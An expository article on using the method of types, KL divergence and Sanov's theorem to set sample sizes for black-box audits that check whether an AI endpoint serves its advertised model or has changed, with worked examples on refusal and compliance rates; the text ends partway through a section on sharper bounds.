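# Sample-size bounds from the method of types for telling apart two output distributions in black-box AI audits

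## What a black-box audit compares

In a black-box audit, the auditor tests an AI model only by sending it prompts and reading its replies. Because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the auditor must judge from a sample of replies whether two models, or one model at two dates, behave alike. To work out how many replies are needed, the auditor can rely partly on the method of types, a counting technique in information theory that Imre Csiszár and János Körner developed, and on Sanov's theorem, which describes how unlikely it is for the frequencies in a sample to stray far from the true probabilities.

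### Access and the two questions

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report on outside assessment of the leading AI companies, distinguishes black-box access from two deeper kinds. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as the probabilities from which it sampled its words. White-box access opens the weights, the internal activations and the architecture. Outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints (addresses at which providers serve models) on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, return word probabilities on request. An auditor gets only the text from the other 77%.

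Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits with different depths of access, numbers of queries and sizes of the auditor's own analysis model. Access determined whether the auditor caught a developer who reported a doctored response, while queries and computing power mattered more for estimating how far a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups. Comparing two output distributions from text alone resembles the estimation task, so the number of queries deserves at least as much care as the terms of access.

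Black-box auditors ask either whether an endpoint is serving the model it advertises or whether the model has changed since it was last checked. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats both questions as comparisons between replies from the endpoint and replies from a reference. The reference is a trusted copy of the model for the first question and the same endpoint at an earlier date for the second.

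There is evidence for both worries. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited unofficial resellers of well-known models in *Real Money, Fake Models* and found that 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity check based on patterns in their replies. This suggests substitution but does not prove it. Chauvin and colleagues observe that regulators assess a model once and then assume that the API keeps serving it. They monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and detected nine likely changes across the 14 endpoints of one provider, Fireworks, and eleven across the 71 endpoints of another, Chutes.

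### From replies to a finite alphabet

A language model's output distribution is the probability it assigns to each possible reply, given a fixed prompt and fixed settings. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) writes this as π(y|x; φ), where y is the reply, x is the prompt, and φ is the decoding parameters.

Most of the randomness is deliberate. A model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It gives each candidate token i a score z_i, and the software then draws the next token with probability exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. If there are only two candidates and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is drawn 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. A provider can therefore change the output distribution without changing the model, which is one reason *CertClaim* (2026)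 tests a service against each of its authorized configurations. Some of the randomness is accidental, because the scores vary with the other requests in the same batch and with the hardware that handles the call.

No sample could cover a distribution over all possible texts, so auditors code each reply as one of a small set of outcomes, called the alphabet, whose size is k. One coded reply to one prompt is a draw, and n is the number of draws. The code must assign every possible reply to an outcome. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask an endpoint to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. They keep a separate category for replies that ignore the format, since failing to follow instructions is also part of a model's behaviour. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, fix the code before they query the suspect endpoint,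 and they pool any outcome they would expect less than once in the planned draws under the reference. The pooling depends only on the reference because an auditor who could redraw the categories after reading the suspect's replies could manufacture a difference.

We will use two examples from here on. In the two-outcome example, a grader marks each reply to a harmful request as complying or not complying (k = 2). The reference model complies 2% of the time and the served model 5%. These rates are realistic. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which used a judge model to label replies as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, reports a harmful-compliance rate of 2.00% for Baichuan2-7B on one benchmark and 4.22% for Airavata-7B on another. The 95% interval around the 2.00% ran from 0.06% to 3.94%. Zhang and colleagues found a gap of similar size between an official endpoint and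 a reseller's. Under one kind of attack, GPT-5-mini's mean harmfulness score was 0.02 at the official endpoint and 0.04 at the reseller's, though this score grades severity and is not strictly a rate.

In the five-category example, the grader sorts replies more finely. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses a similar grader, with four categories for refusal strategies and one for full compliance. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

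| Category | Reference | Served |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 50% | 35% |
| Refusal with reasons | 30% | 42% |
| Other refusal | 10% | 10% |
| Partial compliance | 8% | 8% |
| Full compliance | 2% | 5% |

Merging the top four rows gives back the two-outcome example.

### Independent draws and two kinds of error

Draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when every draw has the same distribution and none affects another. The probability of a series of draws is then the product of their individual probabilities. The reference model complies 2% of the time, so the probability that it gives no compliant reply in 100 i.i.d. draws is 0.98^100, or about 13%. For the served model, which complies 5% of the time, the probability is 0.6%. If a cache returned the first reply 100 times, the 100 replies would provide only as much evidence as one draw, and the reference model's probability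 of giving no compliant reply would be 98%.

In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) assume that separate calls are independent, but that each symbol within a reply depends on the ones before it. The budget for their audit, IRIS, therefore counts calls, regardless of reply length. Wu and colleagues treat independence between calls as an approximation and warn that caching, batching or session routing can break it.

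A false alarm (type I error) is declaring a difference when there is none, and a miss (type II error) is declaring no difference when there is one. Suppose an auditor makes 200 draws in the two-outcome example and flags the endpoint if eight or more replies comply. The reference model would produce eight or more with probability 4.9%, which is the false-alarm rate. The served model would produce seven or fewer with probability 21.3%, which is the miss rate. Lowering the threshold to six cuts the miss rate to 6.2% but raises the false-alarm rate to 21.3%. With the prompt and the code fixed, the auditor can reduce both rates only by making more draws. With 400 draws and a threshold of 14, the false-alarm rate is 3.3% and the miss rate is 6.1%.

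Papers on auditing usually report power, which is one minus the miss rate. Power means little without the false-alarm rate, since a test that flags everything has perfect power. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore requires a false-alarm rate of at most 10% at every honest endpoint in its evaluation before comparing the power of different audits at the same number of requests.

The calculation with 200 draws treated the 2% reference rate as known. That makes it a one-sample test, which compares draws with a reference distribution the auditor already has. A two-sample test checks whether two samples come from the same unknown distribution. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *You've Changed* and use two-sample tests to detect modified models. Wu and colleagues can run a one-sample test because their trusted reference endpoint exposes its probabilities, which they treat as exact.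 Miao and colleagues have only replies from the reference, 1,000 for each prompt, which they compare with 50 from the suspect endpoint. Tests for change over time are nearly always two-sample tests, because the earlier replies are also a sample.

### Measuring the difference

Whether 200 draws are few or many depends on how far apart the two distributions lie, and the natural yardstick for that is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions Q and P on the same alphabet it is

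D(Q||P) = Σ_a Q(a) ln( Q(a) / P(a) ),

the expected log-likelihood ratio of Q to P when Q is the true source. The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm.

In the two-outcome example, let P be the reference and Q the served model. A compliant reply is 2.5 times as probable under Q as under P, so it adds ln 2.5, or 0.916, to the log-likelihood ratio. A reply that does not comply is slightly less probable under Q and subtracts 0.031. The served model complies once in twenty draws, so the log-likelihood ratio grows by about 0.0163 nats per draw on average. Over 200 i.i.d. draws, the expected total is 3.26 nats, or odds of about 26 to 1 in favour of Q. The total has a standard deviation of 2.92 nats, nearly as large as its mean, which is why the test with 200 draws missed the served model one time in five.

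The order of the arguments matters. D(P||Q) is about 0.0121 nats, the average evidence per draw for the reference P when P is the true source. If Q can produce an outcome that P never produces, D(Q||P) is infinite, because a single such reply rules out P.

In the five-category example, D(Q||P) is 0.0623 nats, almost four times what remains after merging the top four rows. Wu and colleagues cite the data-processing inequality, by which coding can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. A coarse code can therefore hide a real difference. Most of the evidence in the table comes from a shift from curt refusals to explained ones, and whether an auditor should care about that shift is a separate question from whether it can be detected.

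Total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities, which equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is symmetric and never exceeds 1. It is 0.03 in the two-outcome example and 0.15 in the five-category one. In the two-outcome example, someone who sees a single draw and guesses which of two equally likely models produced it can be right at most (1 + 0.03)/2 = 51.5% of the time.

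By Pinsker's inequality, D(Q||P) is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. For rates of 2% and 5%, this gives a lower bound of 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018 nats, about a ninth of the actual 0.0163. The bound is almost exact near even odds (rates of 48.5% and 51.5% give a divergence of 0.0018), but it can be very loose for rare outcomes, and harmful compliance is usually rare. Since the number of draws needed varies roughly inversely with the divergence, an auditor who relied only on Pinsker's inequality in this example would plan for about nine times as many draws as necessary.

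### Why fix the number of draws beforehand

An auditor who keeps sampling until the result looks significant will raise false alarms more often than the nominal rate. Choosing the sample size before the first request avoids this. It also gives meaning to a negative result, because "no difference found" is informative only when the chance of a miss is known to be small. Zhang and colleagues tried a distributional test on endpoints they had built themselves and found that it passed 18.67% of the substitutes, and they do not treat a pass as proof of faithful service. Cost is a weaker reason to set the sample size in advance, at least for short replies. The audit by Miao and colleagues takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents in the four cases they priced.

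Recent audits set their query budgets in different ways. Miao and colleagues measured how often their test decided correctly at various budgets. With ten replies per prompt, the rate was 97.8% for one claimed model and 91.5% for another, and with fifty it exceeded 99.5% for all four they examined. These rates apply to the substitutes they tried. In IRIS, Zhang, Zhang and Qin fit the rate at which errors shrink in a small pilot of up to four queries, extrapolate to the target error, and then freeze the budget. They call the pilot rate a budgeting fit, not a theoretical bound. Wu and colleagues plan with a chi-square approximation. For 12 prompts, six endpoints and 90% power, the approximation gives 948 calls per endpoint to detect an average divergence of 0.02 nats, and 1,908 for 0.01. It is most accurate for large samples and small differences, and they use simulation to reach the actual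 verdict.

*Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) derives an explicit formula for a sufficient number of queries to control false alarms when comparing yes/no response rates. The formula relies on assumptions about how those rates vary across rewordings of a query.

Searches of the preprint literature up to December 2026 found no published audit that sets its sample size by the method of types. This is a little surprising, because the method gives a bound that holds at every sample size, which a pilot or a large-sample approximation cannot do. As *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) summarizes it, the probability of observing any given set of frequencies has an upper bound that depends only on the sample size n and the KL divergence of those frequencies from the true distribution. The bound requires i.i.d. draws and a finite alphabet.

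## Types: grouping samples by their frequencies

The bound comes from grouping all possible samples by how often each outcome occurs, ignoring order. Suppose a grader uses three categories and codes five replies in turn as 1, 1, 3, 2, 1. Cover and Thomas (2006) use this sequence as their first example in the textbook chapter *Information Theory and Statistics*. Its type is the list of frequencies of outcomes 1, 2 and 3, which is (3/5, 1/5, 1/5). Its type class contains every ordering of three 1s, one 2 and one 3, a total of 5!/(3!·1!·1!) = 20 sequences.

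The type of a sequence of n draws is the distribution Q, where Q(a) is the fraction of draws that produced outcome a. Statisticians call it the empirical distribution. The type class T(Q) is the set of all sequences of length n whose type is Q. Its size is n! divided by the product of the factorials of the counts nQ(a).

Every frequency in a type is a multiple of 1/n, so most distributions are not types for a given n. In the two-outcome example, the reference model complies 2% of the time, but no sample of 120 draws can have a compliance rate of exactly 2%, because two compliant replies give 1.67% and three give 2.5%. Type classes can also be very large. A sample of 200 draws with eight compliant replies belongs to a class of about 55 trillion sequences, one for each way of placing the eight compliant replies among the 200 draws.

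### There are few types

A type is fixed by k counts, each zero or more, that add up to n. To count the possibilities, write n stars in a row and put k − 1 bars among them. The stars before the first bar give the count of the first outcome, those between the first and second bars give the count of the second, and so on. With n = 4 and k = 3, the pattern ★★|★|★ stands for the counts (2, 1, 1) and ||★★★★ for (0, 0, 4). Each pattern has n + k − 1 positions, and choosing which k − 1 of them hold bars settles the type. The number of types is therefore

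N = C(n + k − 1, k − 1),

where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from m.

For fixed k, N is a polynomial in n of degree k − 1. It is the product of the factors (n + j)/j for j from 1 to k − 1, and since none of these exceeds n + 1, N is at most (n + 1)^(k−1). Cover and Thomas use the simpler bound (n + 1)^k, which lets each of the k counts take any value from 0 to n regardless of the others. That is enough for their theorems, where n goes to infinity. An auditor with a limited budget is better off using the exact count, which for 200 draws in five categories is about 70 million, while (n + 1)^k is about 330 billion.

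With 200 draws from five possible outputs, there are about 70 million types, far fewer than the 5^200 (about 6 × 10^139) possible sequences. Doubling the draws to 400 multiplies the number of types by about 16 and the number of sequences by 5^200.

### Sequences of one type are equally likely

The second fact needs the entropy of a distribution,

H(Q) = −Σ_a Q(a) ln Q(a),

with 0 ln 0 taken as 0. Entropy measures how spread out Q is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, ln k, when all k outcomes are equally likely. The unit here is the nat, as for KL divergence.

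Let the draws be i.i.d. from P, and write P^n(x) for the probability of a particular sequence x of type Q. Outcome a occurs nQ(a) times and contributes a factor P(a) each time, so

P^n(x) = Π_a P(a)^(nQ(a)) = exp( n Σ_a Q(a) ln P(a) ).

Order has already dropped out, since only the counts appear in the product. Replacing ln P(a) by ln Q(a) − ln(Q(a)/P(a)) splits the sum in the exponent into −H(Q) and −D(Q||P), which gives

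P^n(x) = exp( −n[H(Q) + D(Q||P)] ).

If P rules out an outcome that occurs in x, both sides are zero.

If the draws are i.i.d., a log with its eight compliant replies in a row is exactly as probable as one with the eight scattered among the 200 draws, so an auditor can keep only the counts without losing any evidence about P. An auditor who doubts the i.i.d. assumption should also keep the order, because eight compliant replies in a row would be a reason to suspect that the draws affect one another. Extended types for sequences with that kind of dependence also count adjacent pairs of outcomes.

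### The probability of a type class

The auditor observes a type, so the probability that matters is that of the whole class. Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, a tutorial, bound it by comparing P with Q itself. If the draws came from Q, each sequence in T(Q) would have probability exp(−nH(Q)), because D(Q||Q) is zero. Under P each one is less probable by a factor of exp(−nD(Q||P)). Adding up over the class gives an exact identity:

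P^n(T(Q)) = Q^n(T(Q)) × exp(−nD(Q||P)).

The first factor on the right is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and the upper bound follows at once.

For the lower bound we need to know that Q^n(T(Q)) is not too small. The argument is that when the draws come from Q, no type class is more probable than T(Q). Let m_a = nQ(a) be the counts of Q and let j_a be any other list of counts. Both lists add up to n, so some outcome r has j_r > m_r and some outcome s has j_s < m_s. Now change the second list by moving one draw from r to s. By the formula for the size of a class, this multiplies the probability of the class under Q by

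(j_r / m_r) × (m_s / (j_s + 1)).

The first factor is greater than 1 and the second is at least 1, so the move makes the class more probable. (If m_r is zero, the class with counts j_a had probability zero to begin with.) Repeating such moves leads to the counts of Q, where no improving move remains. Since the N type classes share a total probability of 1, the most probable of them has at least 1/N. Hence

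(1/N) exp(−nD(Q||P)) ≤ P^n(T(Q)) ≤ exp(−nD(Q||P)).

The same reasoning bounds the size of the class. Under Q, the class has probability |T(Q)| exp(−nH(Q)), which lies between 1/N and 1, so |T(Q)| lies between exp(nH(Q))/N and exp(nH(Q)).

### A case small enough to list

With three outcomes A, B and C, P = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and four draws, there are 3^4 = 81 sequences and C(6, 2) = 15 types. B and C are equally likely, so types that differ only by swapping their counts share a row in the table. The figures in a row apply to each of its types separately.

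| Counts of A, B, C | Sequences in the class | Probability of one sequence | Probability of the class | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,0,0 | 1 | 16/256 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0042 |
| 3,1,0 and 3,0,1 | 4 | 8/256 | 0.1250 | 0.2963 | 0.0198 |
| 2,2,0 and 2,0,2 | 6 | 4/256 | 0.0938 | 0.2500 | 0.0167 |
| 2,1,1 | 12 | 4/256 | 0.1875 | 1.0000 | 0.0667 |
| 1,3,0 and 1,0,3 | 4 | 2/256 | 0.0313 | 0.0741 | 0.0049 |
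| 1,2,1 and 1,1,2 | 12 | 2/256 | 0.0938 | 0.5000 | 0.0333 |
| 0,4,0 and 0,0,4 | 1 | 1/256 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 0.0003 |
| 0,3,1 and 0,1,3 | 4 | 1/256 | 0.0156 | 0.0370 | 0.0025 |
| 0,2,2 | 6 | 1/256 | 0.0234 | 0.0625 | 0.0042 |

The last row is the type Q = (0, 1/2, 1/2), a sample in which the most common outcome never appears. Its entropy is ln 2, and its divergence from P is also ln 2, because B and C each occur twice as often as expected under P. Each sequence of this type therefore has probability exp(−4 × 2 ln 2) = 1/256. The class has six sequences, so its probability is 6/256, or about 0.023. The upper bound is exp(−4 ln 2) = 1/16, and the lower bound is a fifteenth of that.

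The upper bound is exact when all four draws give the same outcome and loosest, by a factor of 5.3, for the three types in which every outcome appears. This follows from the identity, because the ratio of the true value to the bound is always Q^n(T(Q)), the chance that draws from Q reproduce the frequencies of Q exactly. That chance shrinks slowly as n grows. For 200 draws from the reference model in the two-outcome example, the probability of exactly eight compliant replies is 0.029, and the upper bound is 0.205, about seven times as large. In *The Method of Types* (1998), Csiszár remarks that Stirling's approximation to the factorials would sharpen such bounds but that information theorists seldom need the improvement, though someone who pays for each draw may well want it.

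### Why the method works

An audit verdict that depends only on frequencies, such as "flag the endpoint if at least eight replies comply", picks out a set of types. The probability of a false alarm is then the sum of the probabilities of those type classes under the reference. Each term is at most exp(−nc), where c is the smallest divergence from the reference among the types in the set, and there are at most N terms. So the sum is at most

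N exp(−nc) = exp( −n[c − (ln N)/n] ).

Adding up the classes thus reduces the bound's exponent by (ln N)/n nats per draw. Because N is only a polynomial in n, this reduction goes to zero as the sample grows. With five categories, it is 0.090 nats at 200 draws and 0.014 at 2,000. The served model in the five-category example is only 0.0623 nats from the reference, so at 200 draws the bound on the probability of seeing a type at least that far from the reference would be greater than 1, and useless. At 2,000 draws, most of the exponent remains.

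Bounding the sum one sequence at a time always gives a weaker bound, because there are 5^n sequences and allowing for that many terms weakens the exponent by ln 5, or 1.61 nats per draw, however large the sample. Grouping avoids this loss because the number of sequences in a class, about exp(nH(Q)), cancels the entropy in the probability of each one, leaving only the divergence. *Error exponents for entanglement concentration*, a paper on quantum information, draws each class as a bar whose height is the probability of one sequence, whose width is the number of sequences and whose area is the probability of the class. Only the area matters for an audit, even when a bar is very wide and very low.

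### Types and typical sequences

Types are easy to confuse with typical sequences, which textbooks often use to introduce information theory. A sequence is typical for a source P if its probability under P is roughly exp(−nH(P)). Claude Shannon observed that a long i.i.d. sequence from P almost always has this property. A sequence's type, however, doesn't depend on a source. Every sequence has exactly one type, so the type classes divide up the whole set of sequences, including the very improbable ones.

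In the four-draw case, a definition by probability alone admits sequences whose frequencies are far from P. The entropy of P is 1.5 ln 2, so exp(−4H(P)) is 4/256. Exactly 24 sequences have this probability, and half of them belong to the types (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2), in which one outcome never occurs. The definition also excludes AAAA, the most probable sequence, because its probability is four times too high. Longer samples do not remove the problem. If an auditor makes 400 draws and gets 200 As, 200 Bs and no C, the probability of that sequence under P is exactly exp(−400H(P)), so a check that only scored the transcript's log-probability under the reference would not flag it. Yet the divergence of its type from P is 0.347 nats, and the total probability of all sequences of that type is at most 2^−200.

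Stricter definitions close the gap by using frequencies. Cover and Thomas define one typical set as all sequences whose type diverges from P by at most ε, which makes it a union of type classes. Under their "strong typicality", the frequency of every outcome must be within ε/k of its true probability, and outcomes with zero probability under P must not occur. Oechtering uses a similar condition in the lecture slides *Infotheory for Statistics and Learning* and notes that many coding proofs now rely on it.

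These definitions merge nearby types into one set, which shortens calculations but loses detail about everything outside it. According to Csiszár, typical sequences were enough to show that a good code can make errors as rare as one likes, but not to find how fast the error probability falls as the code gets longer. An auditor also needs that rate to choose a sample size. But Csiszár grants that typical sequences are more robust, because they carry over to some sources with memory and to continuous alphabets where types apparently fail. *The Method of Types for the AWGN Channel* (2023) has since removed part of this limitation by extending types to countable sets of real numbers, which it does by limiting their average square. Audits that sort replies into a few categories do not need this extension.

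### Where the method came from

This kind of counting predates information theory. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann used it in 1877 to study how energy spreads among the molecules of a gas. Sharp and Matschinsky (2015), in *Translation of Ludwig Boltzmann's Paper*, render his two main terms as "complexion", a list of the energy of each molecule, and "state distribution", the number of molecules at each energy. These correspond to a sequence and its type. In Boltzmann's first example, seven molecules share seven units of energy, which gives 1,716 complexions but only 15 state distributions. The most probable state distribution has three molecules with no energy, two with one unit, one with two and one with three, and it accounts for 420 complexions. Boltzmann took every complexion to be equally likely, so the state distribution with the most complexions was the most probable. In an audit, the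 outcomes have unequal probabilities under P, which the divergence accounts for.

Two statisticians' papers supplied much of the rest. Sanov (1957), in *On the probability of large deviations of random magnitudes*, studied how fast the probability of a sample's frequencies being far from the true ones falls as the sample grows, which is the subject of what is now Sanov's theorem. Hoeffding (1965), in *Asymptotically Optimal Tests for Multinomial Distributions*, showed that when the sample is large, the chi-square test of category probabilities, still a common choice, is considerably less powerful than a likelihood ratio test against most alternatives. The result assumes that the permitted false-alarm rate shrinks at a suitable speed as the sample grows, so it does not show that a chi-square test with a fixed 5% rate is inferior.

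Information theorists were using parts of the same idea by the 1960s. Robert Fano studied codes in which every codeword has the same type, and Toby Berger proved a lemma about covering a type class. In 1977 Csiszár, Körner and Katalin Marton gave a new treatment of error exponents, the rates at which the error probabilities of codes decay. They used types to show that a single code and decoder, not designed for any one channel, can achieve a good exponent on many noisy channels. Csiszár and Körner built much of their 1981 book, *Information Theory: Coding Theorems for Discrete Memoryless Systems*, on the method.

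Csiszár wrote in the 1998 survey that the ideas were "already around in the 1970's" but that his research group deserved credit for turning them into a general tool, and he named Körner and Marton as the key coworkers. He was describing his own group's work, but Cover and Thomas also say that Csiszár and Körner fully developed the method, though they leave out Marton. Csiszár added that he and Körner would rely even more on types if they were writing the book again.

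The survey also addresses the objection that general results on large deviations could replace arguments from types. Csiszár accepts this for some applications but argues that in others, bounds that hold for every n give stronger conclusions than results about the limit. The method is still used well outside coding. *Simple and Sharp Generalization Bounds via Lifting* (2025) uses the exact count of types in learning theory, and *Tail exponents of conditional guesswork via the method of types* (2026) applies the method to the number of guesses needed to find a hidden value.

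## Sanov's theorem and the KL ball around a known reference

An auditor who knows the reference distribution P can test an endpoint by drawing n outputs, computing their type P̂, and flagging the endpoint if D(P̂||P) is at least a chosen radius ε. This means the auditor flags the endpoint when P̂ is outside the KL ball around P, which is the set of distributions Q with D(Q||P) below ε.

Suppose 200 replies in the five-category example come out as 84 direct refusals, 72 refusals with reasons, 20 other refusals, 18 partial compliances and 6 full compliances. This type diverges from the reference by 0.0152 nats, so with ε = 0.05 the auditor does not flag the endpoint. Multiplying the divergence by n gives a log-likelihood ratio of 3.03, so the sample is about 21 times as probable under its own frequencies as under the reference. That alone is weak evidence of a difference, because a sample's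 own frequencies always fit it best, and the auditor still needs to know how large the ratio tends to get by chance.

Csiszár gives a reason to define the ball with KL divergence rather than another measure of distance. He shows that if the false-alarm rate must shrink exponentially at rate ε, no other test can make the miss rate shrink at a faster exponential rate than the KL ball does, even a test designed against one particular alternative. This result is about exponents in the limit of large samples and doesn't establish how the tests compare at 200 draws.

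### A bound that holds at every sample size

Each type class outside the ball has probability at most e^(−nε), so adding them up as before gives

Pr( D(P̂||P) ≥ ε ) ≤ C(n+k−1, k−1) e^(−nε).

The exponent is ε and the prefactor is the number of types. The bound does not depend on the reference P, so it is the same for a model that refuses 98% of requests as for one that refuses half.

### Sanov's theorem is a statement about the limit

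Sanov's theorem covers any reasonable set E of distributions, not only the outside of a ball. Let c be the smallest value of D(Q||P) for Q in E. Then, as n goes to infinity,

(1/n) ln Pr( P̂ ∈ E ) → −c.

The probability of landing in E therefore shrinks at a rate that depends only on the member of E closest to P. The two type-class bounds place this probability between e^(−nc′)/N and N e^(−nc), where N is the number of types and c′ is the smallest divergence among the types in E. Since (ln N)/n goes to zero, both bounds shrink at the same exponential rate as long as c′ approaches c.

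That last condition can fail, for example when E contains only the distribution with a compliance rate of exactly 1/√2. No sample has an irrational frequency, so the probability of landing in E is zero at every n, although the divergence is finite. Csiszár notes that the condition holds trivially for open sets. It also holds for the outside of a KL ball, where c = ε, unless the ball contains every distribution. The largest possible divergence from P is ln(1/p), where p is the probability of the rarest outcome, which gives 3.91 nats when p = 2%.

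The theorem does not give a sample size, because its limit is the same whether the prefactor is one or a billion. In the two-outcome example, let E be the set of compliance rates of 5% or more. The limiting exponent is 0.0163 nats per draw. With 200 draws from the reference model, the probability of at least ten compliant replies is 0.0075, which corresponds to 0.0245 nats per draw. With 2,000 draws the exponent is about 0.0176, still 8% above the limit. Here the limiting exponent alone overstates the probability, which is the safe direction, but it can understate the probability of falling outside a ball. If the reference is a fair coin and ε = ln 2, the only samples outside the ball are all heads and all tails. Their total probability is 2 × 2^(−n), twice the value given by the exponent alone.

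Csiszár also derives a corollary: if E has a single closest member Q* and satisfies the condition above, then among samples that land in E, any fixed number of draws behave in the limit like independent draws from Q*. When the reference model produces a compliance rate of 5% or more by chance, its replies therefore look like those of a model that actually complies 5% of the time, and an auditor cannot identify false alarms from the frequencies in flagged samples.

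### Convex sets need no prefactor

The number of types enters the bound because E may have any shape. A set is convex if every mixture of two of its members is also a member. In 1984 Csiszár proved that for a convex set

Pr( P̂ ∈ E ) ≤ e^(−nc)

at every n, with no prefactor at all. Balsubramani (2026), in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, sets out a short argument for this based on a likelihood ratio. Suppose E is closed and does not contain P, and let Q* be its member closest to P, so that D(Q*||P) = c. Take any other member Q. A small step from Q* towards Q stays inside E, so it cannot reduce the divergence from P. The derivative of the divergence in that direction is therefore at least zero, which works out as

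Σ_a Q(a) ln( Q*(a)/P(a) ) ≥ c.

For a sample of type Q, n times the left-hand side is the log-likelihood ratio of Q* to P. Every sample in E therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least e^(nc). This ratio is never negative, and its mean is at most 1 when P is the true source, so by Markov's inequality it reaches e^(nc) with probability at most e^(−nc).

The rule "flag the endpoint if at least eight of 200 replies comply" defines a convex set, because a mixture of two compliance rates of 4% or more is also at least 4%. The upper bound on the probability of exactly eight compliant replies was 0.205, and by Csiszár's theorem 0.205 is also an upper bound on the probability of eight or more, which is actually 0.049. Adding up separate bounds for the 193 types from eight to 200 cannot give a bound below 0.205 and usually gives a higher one.

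The outside of a KL ball is not convex. With a fair coin P as the reference, the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both lie 0.368 nats from P, but mixing them equally gives P, the centre of the ball. Balsubramani gives a more general version, in which P is uniform over k outcomes and the average type among the samples that fall outside the ball is exactly P.

One way around this is to cover the outside of the ball with several convex pieces and add up their bounds. With three or more outcomes, the ball is curved, so no finite number of convex sets can cover the outside without cutting into the ball. But the samples can have only finitely many types, so it is enough to cover those, and a single type is itself a convex set. Using one piece per type gives the prefactor C(n+k−1, k−1) again. In this sense, the method of types is the most wasteful way to divide the outside, and the sharper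 bounds below avoid treating each type separately.

### Solving for the number of draws

To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the auditor needs

nε ≥ ln(1/α) + ln C(n+k−1, k−1).

Since n appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve for it is by iteration. For k = 5, ε = 0.05 and α = 1%, ignoring the prefactor gives n = 93. Putting 93 into the right-hand side and dividing by ε gives 394, and further rounds give 508, 528 and 531, where the value settles.

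Of the 531 draws, the 1% false-alarm target accounts for only 92. The other 439 are needed to offset the prefactor, which is the number of types, about 3.4 billion at 531 draws. Cutting the permitted false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1%, adds 54 draws.

If the number of draws is fixed, an auditor can solve for the radius instead. With 200 draws in five categories and a 1% false-alarm rate, the bound requires a radius of 0.113 nats. This is nearly twice the served model's divergence from the reference, so the test would usually miss the difference.

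### Two outcomes

With k = 2, the distributions lie on a line from 0% to 100% compliance, and the outside of the ball consists of two intervals, one on each side of P. Each is convex and at least ε from P, so

Pr( D(P̂||P) ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−nε).

Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, point out that no constant smaller than 2 works for every P and ε, because the fair coin with ε = ln 2 meets the bound exactly. The method of types has a prefactor of n + 1 here. For a radius of 0.0163 nats and a 1% false-alarm rate, it requires about 685 draws, compared with 326 for the bound with prefactor 2.

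If only a rise in compliance matters, the auditor can flag increases alone, and the requirement falls to 283 draws. This is still conservative, because a rate of 5% would take at least 15 compliant replies out of 283, and the reference model produces that many with probability about 0.0007, far below the permitted 1%.

For a rare outcome, the lower side may not exist. A sample with no compliant replies is 0.0202 nats from a reference of 2%. If the radius is larger than that, the test cannot flag a model for complying too rarely, and the factor of 2 is then unnecessary.

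### Reducing many outcomes to two

Both of the main improvements for larger k begin with the chain rule for KL divergence. Single out the last outcome. Write p̂ for its observed frequency and p for its probability, and write P̂′ and P′ for the frequencies and probabilities of the other outcomes, rescaled to add up to 1. Then

D(P̂||P) = d(p̂||p) + (1 − p̂) D(P̂′||P′),

where d is the divergence between two-outcome distributions. In the five-category example, the first term compares the rates of full compliance. The second compares the mix of the other four categories among the replies that did not fully comply. Repeating the step turns a comparison of k outcomes into k − 1 comparisons of two.

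The simplest way to use the chain rule is to note that if the total is at least ε, one of the k − 1 parts must be at least ε/(k − 1). Mardia and colleagues use this to obtain the bound 2(k − 1)e^(−nε/(k−1)). The prefactor no longer grows with n, but when k = 5 the exponent is a quarter of its former size. For the example with ε = 0.05, the bound requires 535 draws, slightly more than the method of types does.

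Their main result keeps the full exponent by requiring only that the parts together reach ε. Suppose the last outcome occurs l times. This fixes the first part, d, and leaves n − l draws over k − 1 outcomes. For the total to reach ε, the remaining draws must diverge from P′ by at least (ε − d)/(1 − l/n). Multiplying this by n − l gives n(ε − d), so the bound for k − 1 outcomes contains the factor e^(−nε) × e^(nd). The first term already has the full exponent, so only e^(nd) needs to be averaged over the possible values of l. Mardia and colleagues show that this average is at most (e/2)√n for any p.

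Each further outcome therefore multiplies the prefactor by a factor of order √n, whereas it multiplies the number of types by a factor of order n. For three outcomes they obtain 3(1 + (e/2)√n)e^(−nε), and then proceed by induction. At k = 5 and 531 draws, their general formula has a prefactor of about 40,000, compared with 3.4 billion types. The formula lowers the requirement from 531 draws to 286.

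### Agrawal's bound

Agrawal (2020), in *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy*, proves that for every ε above (k − 1)/n

Pr( D(P̂||P) ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(−nε) ( eεn/(k − 1) )^(k−1).

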